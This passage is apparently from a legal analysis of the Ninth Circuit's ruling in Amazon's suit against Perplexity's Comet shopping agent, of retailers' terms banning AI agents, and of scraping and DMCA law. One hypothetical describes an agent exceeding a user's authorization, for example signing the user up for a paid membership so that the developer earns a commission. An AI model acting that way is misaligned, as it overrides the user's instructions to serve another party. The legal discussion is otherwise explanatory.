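A different panel heard the appeal on 11 June. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without anyone thinking Apple has entered the shop. Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers actively direct the Assistant around password-protected pages. Judge Eric Tung suggested another comparison, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

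### How the appeals court reasoned

On 4 August the panel vacated the injunction, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. It started from the definition of access in *Van Buren*, which is about entering a computer, and then looked at which computers had communicated with Amazon's. Suppose a Comet user asks for an electric kettle from Amazon:

1. The browser on the user's laptop requests a page, and Amazon's server sends the page to the laptop.
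2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the laptop to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers work out the next step and send back an instruction, such as to click on a particular kettle.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, and the browser sends the next request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers communicate with the laptop, and the laptop communicates with Amazon. On the evidence the court had, nothing passed directly between the two companies.

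The court then considered whether Perplexity might enter Amazon's computers indirectly, by using the Assistant as its tool. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. "Whoever" means a person, and the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It is the user who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity does not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

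The line about tools and people got the most attention, but it can't decide the case, because someone can break the law by using a tool. The definition of "whoever" that the court quoted includes companies, so Perplexity could have been the one using the tool.

The lack of a direct connection can't decide the question alone either. Suppose a criminal secretly installs a program on a shopper's laptop and controls it from a distant server to use the shopper's Amazon account. The server never contacts Amazon, but almost everyone would still say the criminal had accessed the account. With Comet, by contrast, the shopper chose the program and told it what to buy. The result therefore seems to depend on both the requests coming from the user's device and the user directing the agent.

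The panel conceded that no earlier case was a close match. *Power Ventures* didn't preclude the panel's conclusion, because the judges in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had mostly analyzed authorization. *BrandTotal* was an imperfect match because the Assistant does more than collect data passively.

The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in favor of the accused. The rule matters even in a civil suit under the CFAA because the same words define the civil claim and the crime. If Perplexity had committed a crime by accessing Amazon, a customer who asked it to shop for a kettle might have conspired in that crime or aided it. The court thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose shoppers to prosecution for their choice of browser.

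The state-law claim failed for the same reason, but the reasoning is less convincing here. The CDAFA also covers "causing" a computer "to be accessed", and its definition of access includes causing input to a computer. When Perplexity's server sends an instruction to click on a kettle, it seems to cause input to Amazon's computers. The court replied that the focus is still on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person is the user, but more than one party can cause the same click.

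A 2018 Ninth Circuit case, *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, might have given Perplexity a firmer defense. Rimini, a support company, used automated tools to download Oracle's materials for Oracle's licensees, although Oracle's terms prohibited that method. The court held that someone who is generally permitted to take data doesn't violate the CDAFA by taking it in a prohibited way. Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* treats the case as support for agents, because Rimini's right to the materials came from its customers.

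Amazon also had to show that it would suffer irreparable harm without an injunction. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the court found Amazon's evidence weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant gave customers a worse shopping experience, but the court expected customers to blame the Assistant for that, since they had chosen to use it. The court also found limited evidence of security risks and said that an injunction would "impair consumer choice".

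### What the court left open

"We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the panel wrote. Because it stopped at the first element, it didn't decide whether the Assistant had authorization or whether Amazon had suffered the required kind of loss. It also left tort claims open, and a footnote preserves Amazon's power to regulate its customers through its terms of service. *Power Ventures* still applies to any developer that a court finds to have accessed a site.

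The panel also didn't address whether, "on a different record or new facts," Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that meant Perplexity itself entered Amazon's servers, and it didn't say how much control would be enough. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, predicts in comments added to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) that courts will now examine exactly what developers do to help their users. He predicts that a developer that crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line" will be treated as the one who accessed the site. He expects inconsistent rulings and high legal bills.

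### Amazon's second attempt

On 18 August Amazon petitioned the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. In the petition, Amazon called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling stayed in place, and the case went back to the district court.

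Amazon filed an amended complaint there on 21 September. Constantin reports that in it Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. She says Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law.

The accusation could still revive the hacking claim. The August ruling was a prediction about who would probably win, based on early evidence, and the most important evidence was that Perplexity's servers didn't communicate directly with Amazon's. If Amazon proves that some of the Assistant's requests came from Perplexity's machines, Perplexity would look much more like the one who accessed Amazon in those cases. The court would then have to decide whether Perplexity had authorization, and *Power Ventures* strongly favors Amazon on that question because Amazon had sent a cease-and-desist letter.

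A contradiction might not help Amazon much. If Perplexity's servers had fetched only public product pages, Amazon would have to contend with *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, which casts doubt on using the CFAA where no login is required. If they had entered customers' accounts, Perplexity would have a serious problem, but Amazon would still have to connect its $5,000 of losses to that access. A false statement about a minor technical detail might damage Perplexity's credibility without affecting the reasoning.

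Amazon's allegation about Buy with Pro doesn't depend on what Comet's servers did. Amazon alleges that Perplexity placed these orders through accounts that Perplexity managed. If so, no customer was logged in to their own account, and Perplexity could hardly argue that it was only helping account holders use their accounts. Kerr's agency test would give it little help, because the test protects someone who borrows a customer's authorization. But the orders are old and wouldn't justify an injunction against Comet.

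### The same purchase with three kinds of agent

The ruling covers one product on one set of facts, and how far it reaches depends on how an agent works. The table compares the August reasoning with a test that Wu proposes, using three different agents that log in to the same customer's account and buy the same kettle. Under Wu's test, a developer has the user's authorization as long as its agent is doing the user's errand.

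| Agent | What contacts the shop | Who accesses the shop, on the August reasoning | On Wu's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant in a browser on the user's device | The user's device | The user | The developer shares the user's authorization |
| Browser on the developer's servers | The developer's server | Unsettled, quite possibly the developer | The same |
| Agent that works for days without instructions | Usually the developer's server | Unsettled, and the user's role is weaker | The same, but only for steps that serve the user's task |

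The court ruled on an assistant that runs in a local browser, and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome appears to fit that description. A shop in the Ninth Circuit that wanted to sue over such an agent under the CFAA would need evidence that the developer did more than receive page contents and return instructions.

Shops complain that Comet didn't announce itself and allegedly evaded a block, but these facts bear on whether it had permission, which a court doesn't need to decide if it has already found that the developer didn't access the shop. Wu argues that the evasion shouldn't matter even if the court does reach that question, because Amazon's block was aimed at the customer's choice of software while the customer's password remained valid. That seems too generous to Perplexity, because *Van Buren* left open which barriers count as gates, and a block that engineers built to keep one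 program out is at least a technical barrier.

Some agents, such as Google-Agent, run the browser on the developer's servers, and OpenAI has described its ChatGPT agent as using "its own virtual computer". The developer's machine then sends the login request and receives the order history, so the fact that the Ninth Circuit relied on most is absent. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) warns that such a design "may yield a different result". If the court found that the developer had accessed the shop, a cease-and-desist letter would probably decide the question of authorization, as in *Power Ventures*.

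If Meta's Muse sends its requests to Amazon from the virtual machines that Meta hosts, Amazon has a better CFAA claim against Meta than it had against Perplexity.

The developer would have a weaker case than Perplexity, but still a plausible one. It could argue that the user is operating a rented computer, like someone who shops online using a machine rented from a cloud company. Goldman mentions the *Cablevision* case, about a service that recorded television programs on the company's own equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. That was a copyright case, but it shows that judges don't always treat the owner of a machine as the person who acts through it. The lenity argument also applies when the agent runs on a server, since customers would be just as exposed to prosecution if sending the agent were a crime.

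Suppose the user tells an agent to replace anything in the kitchen that breaks, for up to $100 a month, then gives it no instructions for two weeks. On the tenth day a sensor reports that the kettle has failed. The agent picks a shop the user has never heard of, opens an account in the user's name and places an order. An agent like this usually has to run on a server because people close their laptops, and that already puts it in the less certain category.

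The user also gives much less direction. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* quotes the court's description of the Assistant as unable to "operate wholly independently". It relied on the user's direction and on instructions from Perplexity's servers. Without the user's direction, it is harder to say that the user intentionally accessed that particular shop. The agent can't be the one who intentionally accessed it, because it isn't a person, and the developer may not have known that the shop existed. Judge Hinderaker's question about intent would then have no good answer, and perhaps nobody would have violated the CFAA, even if the shop objected and suffered a loss.

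An agency test deals with this better because it depends on what the user authorized. If a user asks an agent to replace a kettle, that instruction covers opening an account with the shop when one is needed. It does not cover signing the user up for a paid membership so that the developer earns a commission. The agent would also exceed its authorization if it kept buying after the user had canceled the service. Both would be violations even if the shop never noticed.

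The CFAA has another gap when it comes to long-running agents. In *Power Ventures*, a site told one company to stop, but a long-running agent may visit hundreds of shops that have never heard of its developer. The agent would need to notice when a shop revokes its permission, stop, and tell the user. A developer that ignored a popup like the one Amazon showed to Muse users would have trouble claiming later that it didn't know permission had been revoked.

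### Should it matter whose computer sends the request?

Wu's main objection to the ruling is that it makes federal criminal liability depend on where the software runs. A customer can buy the same kettle through Comet or through an agent on a remote server, and the shop gets the same order either way. Yet the remote agent's developer may have broken a hacking law, while Comet's developer has not. Since agents are increasingly moving to developers' servers, Wu doesn't expect the distinction to last.

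The ruling also gives developers a reason to change their designs. Wilson Sonsini advises them to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use. This advice makes legal sense because, under the August reasoning, running agents on developers' servers carries more legal risk under the CFAA than running them on users' devices. But it could make agents harder to manage, since sites can identify agents more easily when they run on developers' servers.

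In the court's defense, the law is about accessing computers, and a judge can hardly decide who accessed a computer without asking which machines communicated with it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity, calls the result right both legally and technically. A developer can also check which machines will communicate with a site before releasing a product, which is important when a mistake could be a crime. The court said only that this law didn't forbid Comet's design, not that the design was fair to Amazon.

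Wu's test addresses a better question, whether the agent was doing the user's errand, but it would be harder to apply because the shop never sees what the user asked for. Wu answers that the shop can examine the requests it receives and obtain the rest through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. That helps Amazon, which can afford a lawsuit, but not the kettle shop. Signed records of what a user authorized would make the test much more practical, because the shop could compare the order with the user's instruction without suing.

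To adopt his test, a court would also have to limit *Power Ventures*. Under that decision, a developer that has accessed a site needs the site's permission as well as the user's. The August panel avoided this conflict by ending its analysis at the question of access. The court would probably have to address it in a case about an agent that runs on a developer's servers.

### What the ruling means for customers

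The court cleared Perplexity by holding that the user is the one who accesses Amazon. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against Perplexity's users.

Amazon would probably lose in the ordinary case, because the customer has an account that Amazon opened and a working password. *Van Buren* protects people who enter where they are allowed to, even if they break a rule about how they use what they find there, and a ban on AI agents looks like that kind of rule. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would also be awkward for Amazon. The court ruled partly to keep shoppers from facing criminal liability, so it would be strange to read its opinion as making them liable.

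Customers still face some risk. The Supreme Court didn't decide in *Van Buren* whether limits in a contract can count as gates. Amazon could also go beyond publishing a rule, by closing a customer's account or writing to that customer to revoke permission to enter the store. A customer who then sent an agent in through a relative's account would be in a much worse legal position than one who had never read the conditions of use. Prosecutors have little reason to pursue someone over a small purchase, but a company that wanted to discourage agents could threaten a few customers with civil suits.

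Goldman also recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case about software that helped ticket brokers buy up scarce concert tickets. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software while RMG kept helping them, for instance by relaying their requests through many network addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. If courts applied the August reasoning to all of those theories, Ticketmaster might have had to sue its own customers. Goldman thinks it's also possible that Amazon could still beat Perplexity under some other law. That would be better for customers, since a shop that can sue the developer has less reason to pursue them.

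## Can terms of service forbid customers to use agents?

The Ninth Circuit wrote in a footnote to its August ruling for Perplexity that Amazon may still regulate access "via private terms of service for its users" (quoted in Goldman's comments on McCarthy's post). Amazon can therefore try to forbid its customers to shop through agents, provided the ban is in a contract that binds them.

Contract is now the most obvious legal tool a site has left against an agent on the customer's own device. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026) predicts that contractual limits on users will become more important. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) advises retailers to prohibit agents explicitly and to make customers' consent conspicuous. A shop that sues for breach of contract has to prove that somebody agreed to a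 rule and broke it, but it doesn't have to prove who accessed its computers or that it lost $5,000. The drawback is that the person it sues is usually a customer it wants to keep.

### What the clauses forbid

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) define an agent as software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone. They require an agent to give its name in the User-Agent header of every request and to answer truthfully if asked whether it is a human or a computer. They also forbid it to imitate human typing, solve the puzzles that sites use to detect programs, or get around a block.

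Even an agent that follows all of these rules must stay out once Amazon has asked it to, so this is more than a ban on unidentified agents. A customer who wants to comply depends on the developer, who controls the header. The definition is broad and might cover a password manager that fills in the login form. Amazon has since put similar requirements into its contract with sellers.

JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* have the same definition almost word for word, and the bank likewise requires agents to identify themselves and to leave when told. It adds that customers are responsible if an agent misinterprets their instructions or exceeds the authority they gave it.

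The 22 March version of Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026) allows only agents that both the customer and Target have approved. The customer can revoke an agent's access in the account settings, and Target treats whatever the agent does within its permissions as authorized by the customer. The only other tools customers may use to navigate the site are Target's own search and "generally publicly available browsers". Anyone can download Comet, so a Comet user might argue that it is one of these browsers. Target would reply that another part of the terms expressly prohibits unauthorized agentic tools. Courts often resolve such ambiguities against the company that wrote the contract.

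eBay already prohibited "automated means" of access without its permission. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, compares that clause with the version that took effect for existing users on 20 February 2026. The new version adds examples, including buy-for-me agents and any process that tries to place orders "without human review". A reader could easily conclude that eBay allows orders a human has reviewed. But the phrase is only an example of the wider ban, so an agent that shows its user the order first may still break the rule.

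eBay's stated aim is to preserve the experience of human buyers and stop uncontrolled bots, according to Mingas (2026), in *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*. EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* presumes that the ban spares OpenAI, which has worked with eBay on a trial of its Operator agent. If so, eBay can use the permission requirement to choose its partners.

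United Airlines went further in November 2026. Rijo's *United bans AI agents from buying its tickets, seats and upgrades* (2026) reports that the airline's Rule 6.J.6 forbids agents to buy tickets even when the traveler supervises or approves each step. The rule also covers travel agencies' tools, though an agent may still show fares. Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026) lists check-in and account changes among the forbidden tasks. According to Southern's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* (2026), an agent needs United's written permission, while search engines may index the airline's public pages. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) reports that United cited security risks and possible violations of federal rules.

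| Site | Agent that hides what it is | Agent that identifies itself | Does the customer's approval of each order help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Forbidden | Allowed until Amazon objects | No |
| JPMorgan Chase | Forbidden | Allowed until the bank objects | No |
| Target | Forbidden | Only if Target has approved it | No |
| eBay | Forbidden | Only with eBay's permission | Unclear |
| United | Forbidden to buy | May buy only with written permission | No |

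A shop that bans unidentified agents wants to know what is using its site. A shop that bans orders without human review wants to avoid mistaken purchases, and so does the customer. United's rule applies even to an agent that has identified itself and whose user has checked the flight, the price and the name on the ticket, so neither concern can fully explain it. None of the five companies gives customers a right to use such an agent.

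### Has the customer agreed?

American courts generally enforce online terms against someone who had conspicuous notice of them and took an action that clearly showed agreement. The Ninth Circuit stated roughly this test in *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022). Ticking a box beside a visible link to the terms normally meets this test.

Merely posting terms on a website often doesn't bind customers to them. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a customer sued after the bookseller canceled his order for two discounted tablets. Barnes & Noble tried to rely on terms linked at the bottom of its pages, close to the checkout buttons. The Ninth Circuit held that the terms didn't bind him, because he had no actual knowledge of them and nothing had required him to accept them.

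Amazon and JPMorgan Chase both treat use of their sites as acceptance of their terms. This matters more for people who haven't logged in than for customers who clicked to accept the terms when they opened an account. If the kettle buyer's agent only compares prices at ten shops, most of those shops will have trouble showing that the buyer agreed to their terms.

Terms of service can bind a user who knew about them but never clicked to accept them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio's program queried Register.com's database of domain names every day, and each response came with terms of use. Verio admitted that it knew the terms but denied accepting them. The federal appeals court in New York held Verio to the terms because it had kept taking the data.

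Another problem is that many customers joined before any shop had rules about AI agents. In *Jackson v. Amazon* (2023), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a delivery driver to revised terms because Amazon hadn't shown that its email gave him adequate notice of them. On 14 August 2026, ten days after the Perplexity ruling, Amazon emailed its customers about new Conditions of Use. PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026) reports that the email was about how to resolve disputes and which law applies. The section on agents didn't change, and Amazon didn't draw attention to it. Customers accept the new conditions by continuing to use Amazon, and they can't opt out.

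A customer who has never heard of the rule on agents may therefore have a reasonable argument against it. The argument is much weaker for a Muse user who saw Amazon's popup and then tried again, because the popup gave that person notice of the rule at the moment it applied.

### When the agent clicks "I agree"

Suppose the agent finds the kettle at a shop where the user has no account. It opens an account, accepts the terms by ticking a box the user never sees, and places the order.

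The law on automated contracts is older than AI agents and mostly favors the shop. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no person was aware of what they did or reviewed the resulting terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds the condition that the program's action must be legally attributable to the person it would bind.

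The agent's acceptance of the shop's terms is easy to attribute to the user, who asked for a purchase that required it. The Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's Assistant as a tool supports this, since people are normally responsible for what they do with their tools. A user who told the agent never to accept terms without asking has a better argument against being bound, but the shop couldn't have known about that instruction. A court might well hold the user to the terms and leave the user to resolve any complaint with the developer.

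The 1999 act gives users little help when their own agents make mistakes. It lets a person undo certain errors made while dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave no chance to correct them. This may cover a person who types 10 instead of 1 into a shop's automated order form, but the act has no equally clear rule for a person whose own agent makes that mistake.

An agent could click to accept terms that prohibit agents. The shop would then have to rely on that click to prove that the customer promised not to send an agent. It could do so without strictly contradicting itself, because a customer can agree to terms through a tool that those terms forbid. A shop that doesn't want to rely on such a click could require a person to confirm the terms by email.

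### What the Bright Data rulings exclude

Two rulings from 2024 limit what a site can achieve with its terms. Both concern Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects and sells data from websites.

Meta sued Bright Data for collecting public information from Facebook and Instagram. Bright Data had accounts on both services, so it had accepted their terms, which prohibited automated collection. Meta argued that the prohibition covered all of Bright Data's scraping, even after Bright Data closed the accounts. In January 2024 Judge Edward Chen of the federal district court in San Francisco granted summary judgment to Bright Data on the contract claim. He read the terms as governing what people do as users of the services. Anyone could scrape public pages without logging in, and Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Meta dropped the rest of its case the next month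 and didn't appeal.

On this reasoning, a customer's agent that reads a shop's public pages while logged out may be outside the customer's contract with the shop. But the judge was interpreting Meta's wording, and a company can change its wording. Meta has since extended its prohibition to automated collection by people who aren't logged in. Target's terms treat anyone who interacts with its site through a robot or a browser as using the site, even if someone else installed the program. Terms like these can settle what the contract covers, but the site still has to show that a logged-out visitor agreed to it.

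The second case, *X v. Bright Data*, was about copying public posts from the social network X. In May 2024 Judge William Alsup, of the same court, dismissed X's complaint. The claims about access to X's servers failed because X hadn't plausibly alleged that the scraping harmed it. The judge held that federal copyright law displaced X's state-law claims about copying and selling the posts, including breach of contract. The people who write posts on X keep the copyright, and X has only a nonexclusive license. If X could use contracts to forbid everyone to copy the posts, it would have a power that copyright law gives to the authors, without the limits that Congress placed on that power, such as fair use.

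In November 2024 Alsup let X revive part of the suit with new allegations that scraping had impaired its servers, but he didn't let it revive the claims about copying. Other courts differ on how far copyright law overrides contracts. The Second Circuit held in 2022 that copyright law barred the lyrics site Genius from suing Google for copying song lyrics in breach of the site's terms. The Seventh Circuit enforced a software license in 1996 that restricted the use of telephone listings, even though copyright doesn't protect them.

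*X v. Bright Data* is therefore some help to an agent that copies public reviews to summarize them, but almost none to one that orders a kettle, because a rule about who may press the order button doesn't resemble copyright.

### Can the site sue the developer?

Sites would rather sue one developer than thousands of customers. The developer may have agreed to the terms itself, for example by continuing to send requests from its own servers after the site told it about the terms, as in *Register.com*. A federal court in Texas used similar reasoning in 2021 when it ordered the travel company Kiwi to stop selling Southwest Airlines tickets in breach of Southwest's posted terms. This reasoning applies better to agents that run on a developer's servers than to Comet, because the Ninth Circuit treated the Comet user as the visitor.

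A developer that never agreed to the terms can still be liable for inducing its users to break them. In California, the site generally has to show that:

1. it had a valid contract with the user,
2. the developer knew about the contract,
3. the developer intentionally acted to bring about a breach,
4. the user actually broke the contract, and
5. the site suffered damage as a result.

A cease-and-desist letter usually satisfies the second element. The Ninth Circuit's *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) is the closest precedent for the other elements. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically in customers' accounts. Blizzard, which runs the game, prohibited bots in its terms and banned most Glider users after detecting the program. MDY then changed Glider to avoid detection. Blizzard claimed that it spent $940,000 a year responding to complaints about bots.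 The court held that players who used Glider broke their contracts but didn't thereby infringe Blizzard's copyright. It also held that copyright law didn't displace Blizzard's claim against MDY for inducing those breaches, but it sent that claim to trial because the parties disputed whether MDY had acted improperly.

Much of this resembles Amazon's account of Comet, but the harm is different. Glider users gained an advantage over people who played the game themselves, while a customer who buys a kettle through Comet doesn't disadvantage other customers. Amazon might claim lost advertising revenue, but it would have to show that customers were obliged to look at its ads.

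A further obstacle is *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), in which California's Supreme Court held that anyone who sues over interference with a contract that a party can end at will must show that the defendant did something independently wrongful, such as breaking a law. Amazon's customers can leave whenever they like, and Amazon reserves the right to close their accounts at its sole discretion. If a court applied *Ixchel* to Amazon's terms, Amazon would have to prove both that Perplexity helped customers break them and that it did something like commit fraud or gain illegal access. The August ruling has made illegal access harder to prove. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) still counts contract, copyright and tort claims among those that may work for sites.

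### European law

The main European ruling on such terms also involved a travel seller, the Dutch company PR Aviation, whose website compared budget airlines' fares and took bookings for a commission. It got some of its data from Ryanair's site, where visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that prohibited automated extraction for commercial purposes. Ryanair sued, and the Dutch Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the 1996 directive on databases prevented Ryanair from imposing that limit.

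The directive gives lawful users of protected databases some rights that no contract can remove. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that these rights don't apply to a database protected by neither copyright nor the directive's special database right, so its owner may restrict use by contract, subject to national law. Oddly, a company that put too little investment or creativity into its database to earn protection can impose tighter contractual limits than one that earned it. The ruling supports a shop that makes visitors accept a rule against agents before they see its prices.

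National law can still weaken the rule. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a portal that booked Ryanair flights for travelers did not compete unfairly merely by disregarding Ryanair's terms, which prohibited this. The court indicated that the result might differ if the portal had bypassed technical protection.

Consumers have another defense under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, which doesn't protect companies such as PR Aviation. A standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. A rule that agents must identify themselves would probably pass this test, because it barely burdens the customer and the shop has a legitimate reason for it. A term that let the shop close an account without notice and keep the store credit would be much more likely to fail. The directive lists terms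 that may be unfair, including those that let a business end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, unless there are serious grounds, and those that let it keep payments for services not yet supplied.

American law has no equally broad test. A customer can argue that a term is unconscionable, but courts usually require both an unfair bargaining process and a very one-sided term. A ban on shopping bots is hardly one-sided enough to qualify.

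### What a site can do to its customer

Suppose the shop proves that its customer agreed not to use an agent but then used one to buy the kettle. Damages for breach of contract compensate for loss, and the shop lost a few dollars at most. It sold the kettle at its normal price and perhaps missed the chance to show an ad or sell a warranty.

A site can set damages in advance. Since November 2024, X's terms have set damages of $15,000 for each million posts that someone accesses in a day beyond the permitted amount. Courts enforce such sums if they are a reasonable estimate of loss and not a penalty. That might work against a company that scrapes in bulk, but any reasonable estimate of the loss from a customer's agent buying one kettle would be small.

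Closing the account hurts the customer much more and doesn't require a court. Amazon reserves the right to close accounts and cancel orders, and Target can end a customer's use of its site "for no reason". Neither company needs a clause about agents to close an account, but the clause gives it a reason to include in the customer's notice and a breach to cite if it sues the agent's developer.

A customer who objects has limited options. Under Amazon's new conditions, the customer must first go through a dispute procedure with a 60-day negotiation period, after which the dispute usually goes to individual arbitration. Disputes that qualify can still go to small claims court, and Amazon says it will pay most of the cost of arbitration. But PPC Land points out that an award in one customer's case sets no precedent for others. Even if several customers persuaded arbitrators that the ban on agents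 didn't bind them, Amazon could keep applying it to everyone else.

Much more money can be at stake at a bank. If a customer tells an agent to pay a $45 bill and it pays $450, JPMorgan Chase's terms make the customer responsible. Federal law limits consumers' losses from unauthorized electronic transfers, and a bank can't remove that protection by contract. But the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, has warned that the limit may not apply when agents are involved. The law generally doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorized if the consumer gave the card or password to the person who made it. If the agent is only a tool, the bank can argue that the consumer made the transfer. A customer has a better claim if a thief hijacked the agent, because the rules cover transfers by someone who obtained the means of access through fraud.

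### Does it matter that nobody reads the terms?

It is something of a fiction to treat a ban on agents in the terms of service as the customer's own promise, because hardly any customers have read these clauses and none can negotiate them. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the license agreement. Amazon's conditions are supposed to bind even the other members of the customer's household.

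The shop can reply that it doesn't need to negotiate its terms with customers. A shop may refuse telephone orders, limit each buyer to two kettles or sell only in its own stores, and customers who dislike this can go elsewhere. Most people don't read the returns policy either, but they still expect it to apply.

In his comments on McCarthy's post, Goldman sees merit in both positions. He worries that people would have to research whether they may visit each site, or risk liability without knowing it. He also asks why the law shouldn't support a preference that Amazon has expressed so clearly, though he expects site operators to claim more control than they need.

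The shop's reply is convincing for a kettle shop, which has many competitors and can post its rule where customers will see it. It is weaker for a bank that holds the customer's savings, or an airline with the only direct flight, because going elsewhere is much harder for the customer. The strength of the reply also depends on the rule. Customers might be surprised to learn that an agent has to give its name, but few would object. A traveler who checked every detail before an agent pressed the button would have more reason to feel trapped by a clause nobody had pointed out.

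A site can easily deal with unread terms. It could state its rule on agents in one sentence at login, ask customers to accept it, and warn them before closing their account over a first violation.

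## What do the scraping lawsuits settle about agents?

American courts have decided very few cases about AI agents, but they have dealt with scraping, the automated extraction of data from web pages, for more than 25 years. A typical scraping company visits sites on its own initiative and may copy millions of pages, which it keeps to sell or to train a model on. Most scrapers collect what anyone can see without an account. The kettle buyer's agent, by contrast, visits because a customer sent it, opens perhaps a few dozen pages, and has no use for them once it has ordered the kettle. An agent that buys something also usually works inside the customer's account.

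User-triggered fetchers fall in between. A user's question starts the visit, but some services keep the page and use it to answer other people's questions.

Scraping rulings still shape the rules for agents because the same laws cover both. None of these laws mentions AI agents, so a judge deciding whether an agent may bypass a bot filter will look at earlier rulings on scrapers that did. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit drew its main comparisons with companies that had collected data from Facebook.

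### How hiQ won its appeal and lost its case

hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers analyses of them, such as predictions of which employees might quit. In 2017 LinkedIn told hiQ to stop. hiQ sued and won a preliminary injunction that required LinkedIn to let it continue. Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* traces what happened next. The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in 2019, the Supreme Court vacated that decision in 2021, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction again in April 2022.

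The 2022 opinion in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* compared authorization to a gate, following *Van Buren*. A public profile has no gate, so reading it probably isn't accessing a computer "without authorization" under the CFAA, even after the site has objected. The ruling was preliminary, and hiQ only had to raise serious questions about the law to keep its injunction. The court also listed claims that sites could still bring against scrapers, including trespass to chattels, unjust enrichment and breach of contract.

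*hiQ's CFAA Wins Don't Mean It Can Freely Scrape* (2022), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes hiQ as dormant and effectively insolvent since 2019. The district court dissolved the injunction because hiQ had no business left to protect. In November 2022 the same court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping. Neuburger (2022), in *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn's Terms Prohibiting Scraping*, calls the ruling mixed because the court mostly refused to decide the main contract and CFAA issues without a trial. hiQ could still have argued that LinkedIn had known about the scraping for years and tolerated it.

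The companies settled in December 2022, before trial, and the court entered a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and permanently barred it from scraping LinkedIn. hiQ also had to delete its source code, data and algorithms. It accepted liability under the CFAA and, according to Morgan Lewis' *LinkedIn v. hiQ* (2022), under California tort law. ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022) points out that these admissions bind nobody else, because hiQ agreed to them and no judge had to decide whether they were correct.

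An agent that opens a kettle page without logging in is therefore well protected from CFAA claims, at least in the Ninth Circuit, but hiQ v. LinkedIn gives it little protection against other claims. LinkedIn had the most success with its contract claim, and hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's terms as a user. A shop would find it harder to make that claim against a developer that has never had an account there.

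### Copyright law's rule against breaking locks

After *hiQ*, sites that wanted to keep programs away from public pages needed a different federal law. Several have tried section 1201 of the copyright statute, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, largely to stop people from breaking the encryption on films and software. Section 1201(a)(1) forbids circumventing a technical lock on a copyrighted work. To win, a site has to show that:

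1. a technological measure "effectively controls access", meaning that visitors normally have to supply information or go through some process to get in,
2. copyright protects what is behind it,
3. the measure operates with the copyright owner's authority,
4. the defendant avoided or bypassed it without that authority, and
5. the site suffered an injury.

Section 1201(a)(2) separately forbids making or providing tools for circumvention.

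This law is attractive to a site because it applies even if the visitor never agreed to any terms, and the site doesn't have to prove $5,000 in losses. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so a program that got past a filter 1,000 times could cost its operator between $200,000 and $2.5 million.

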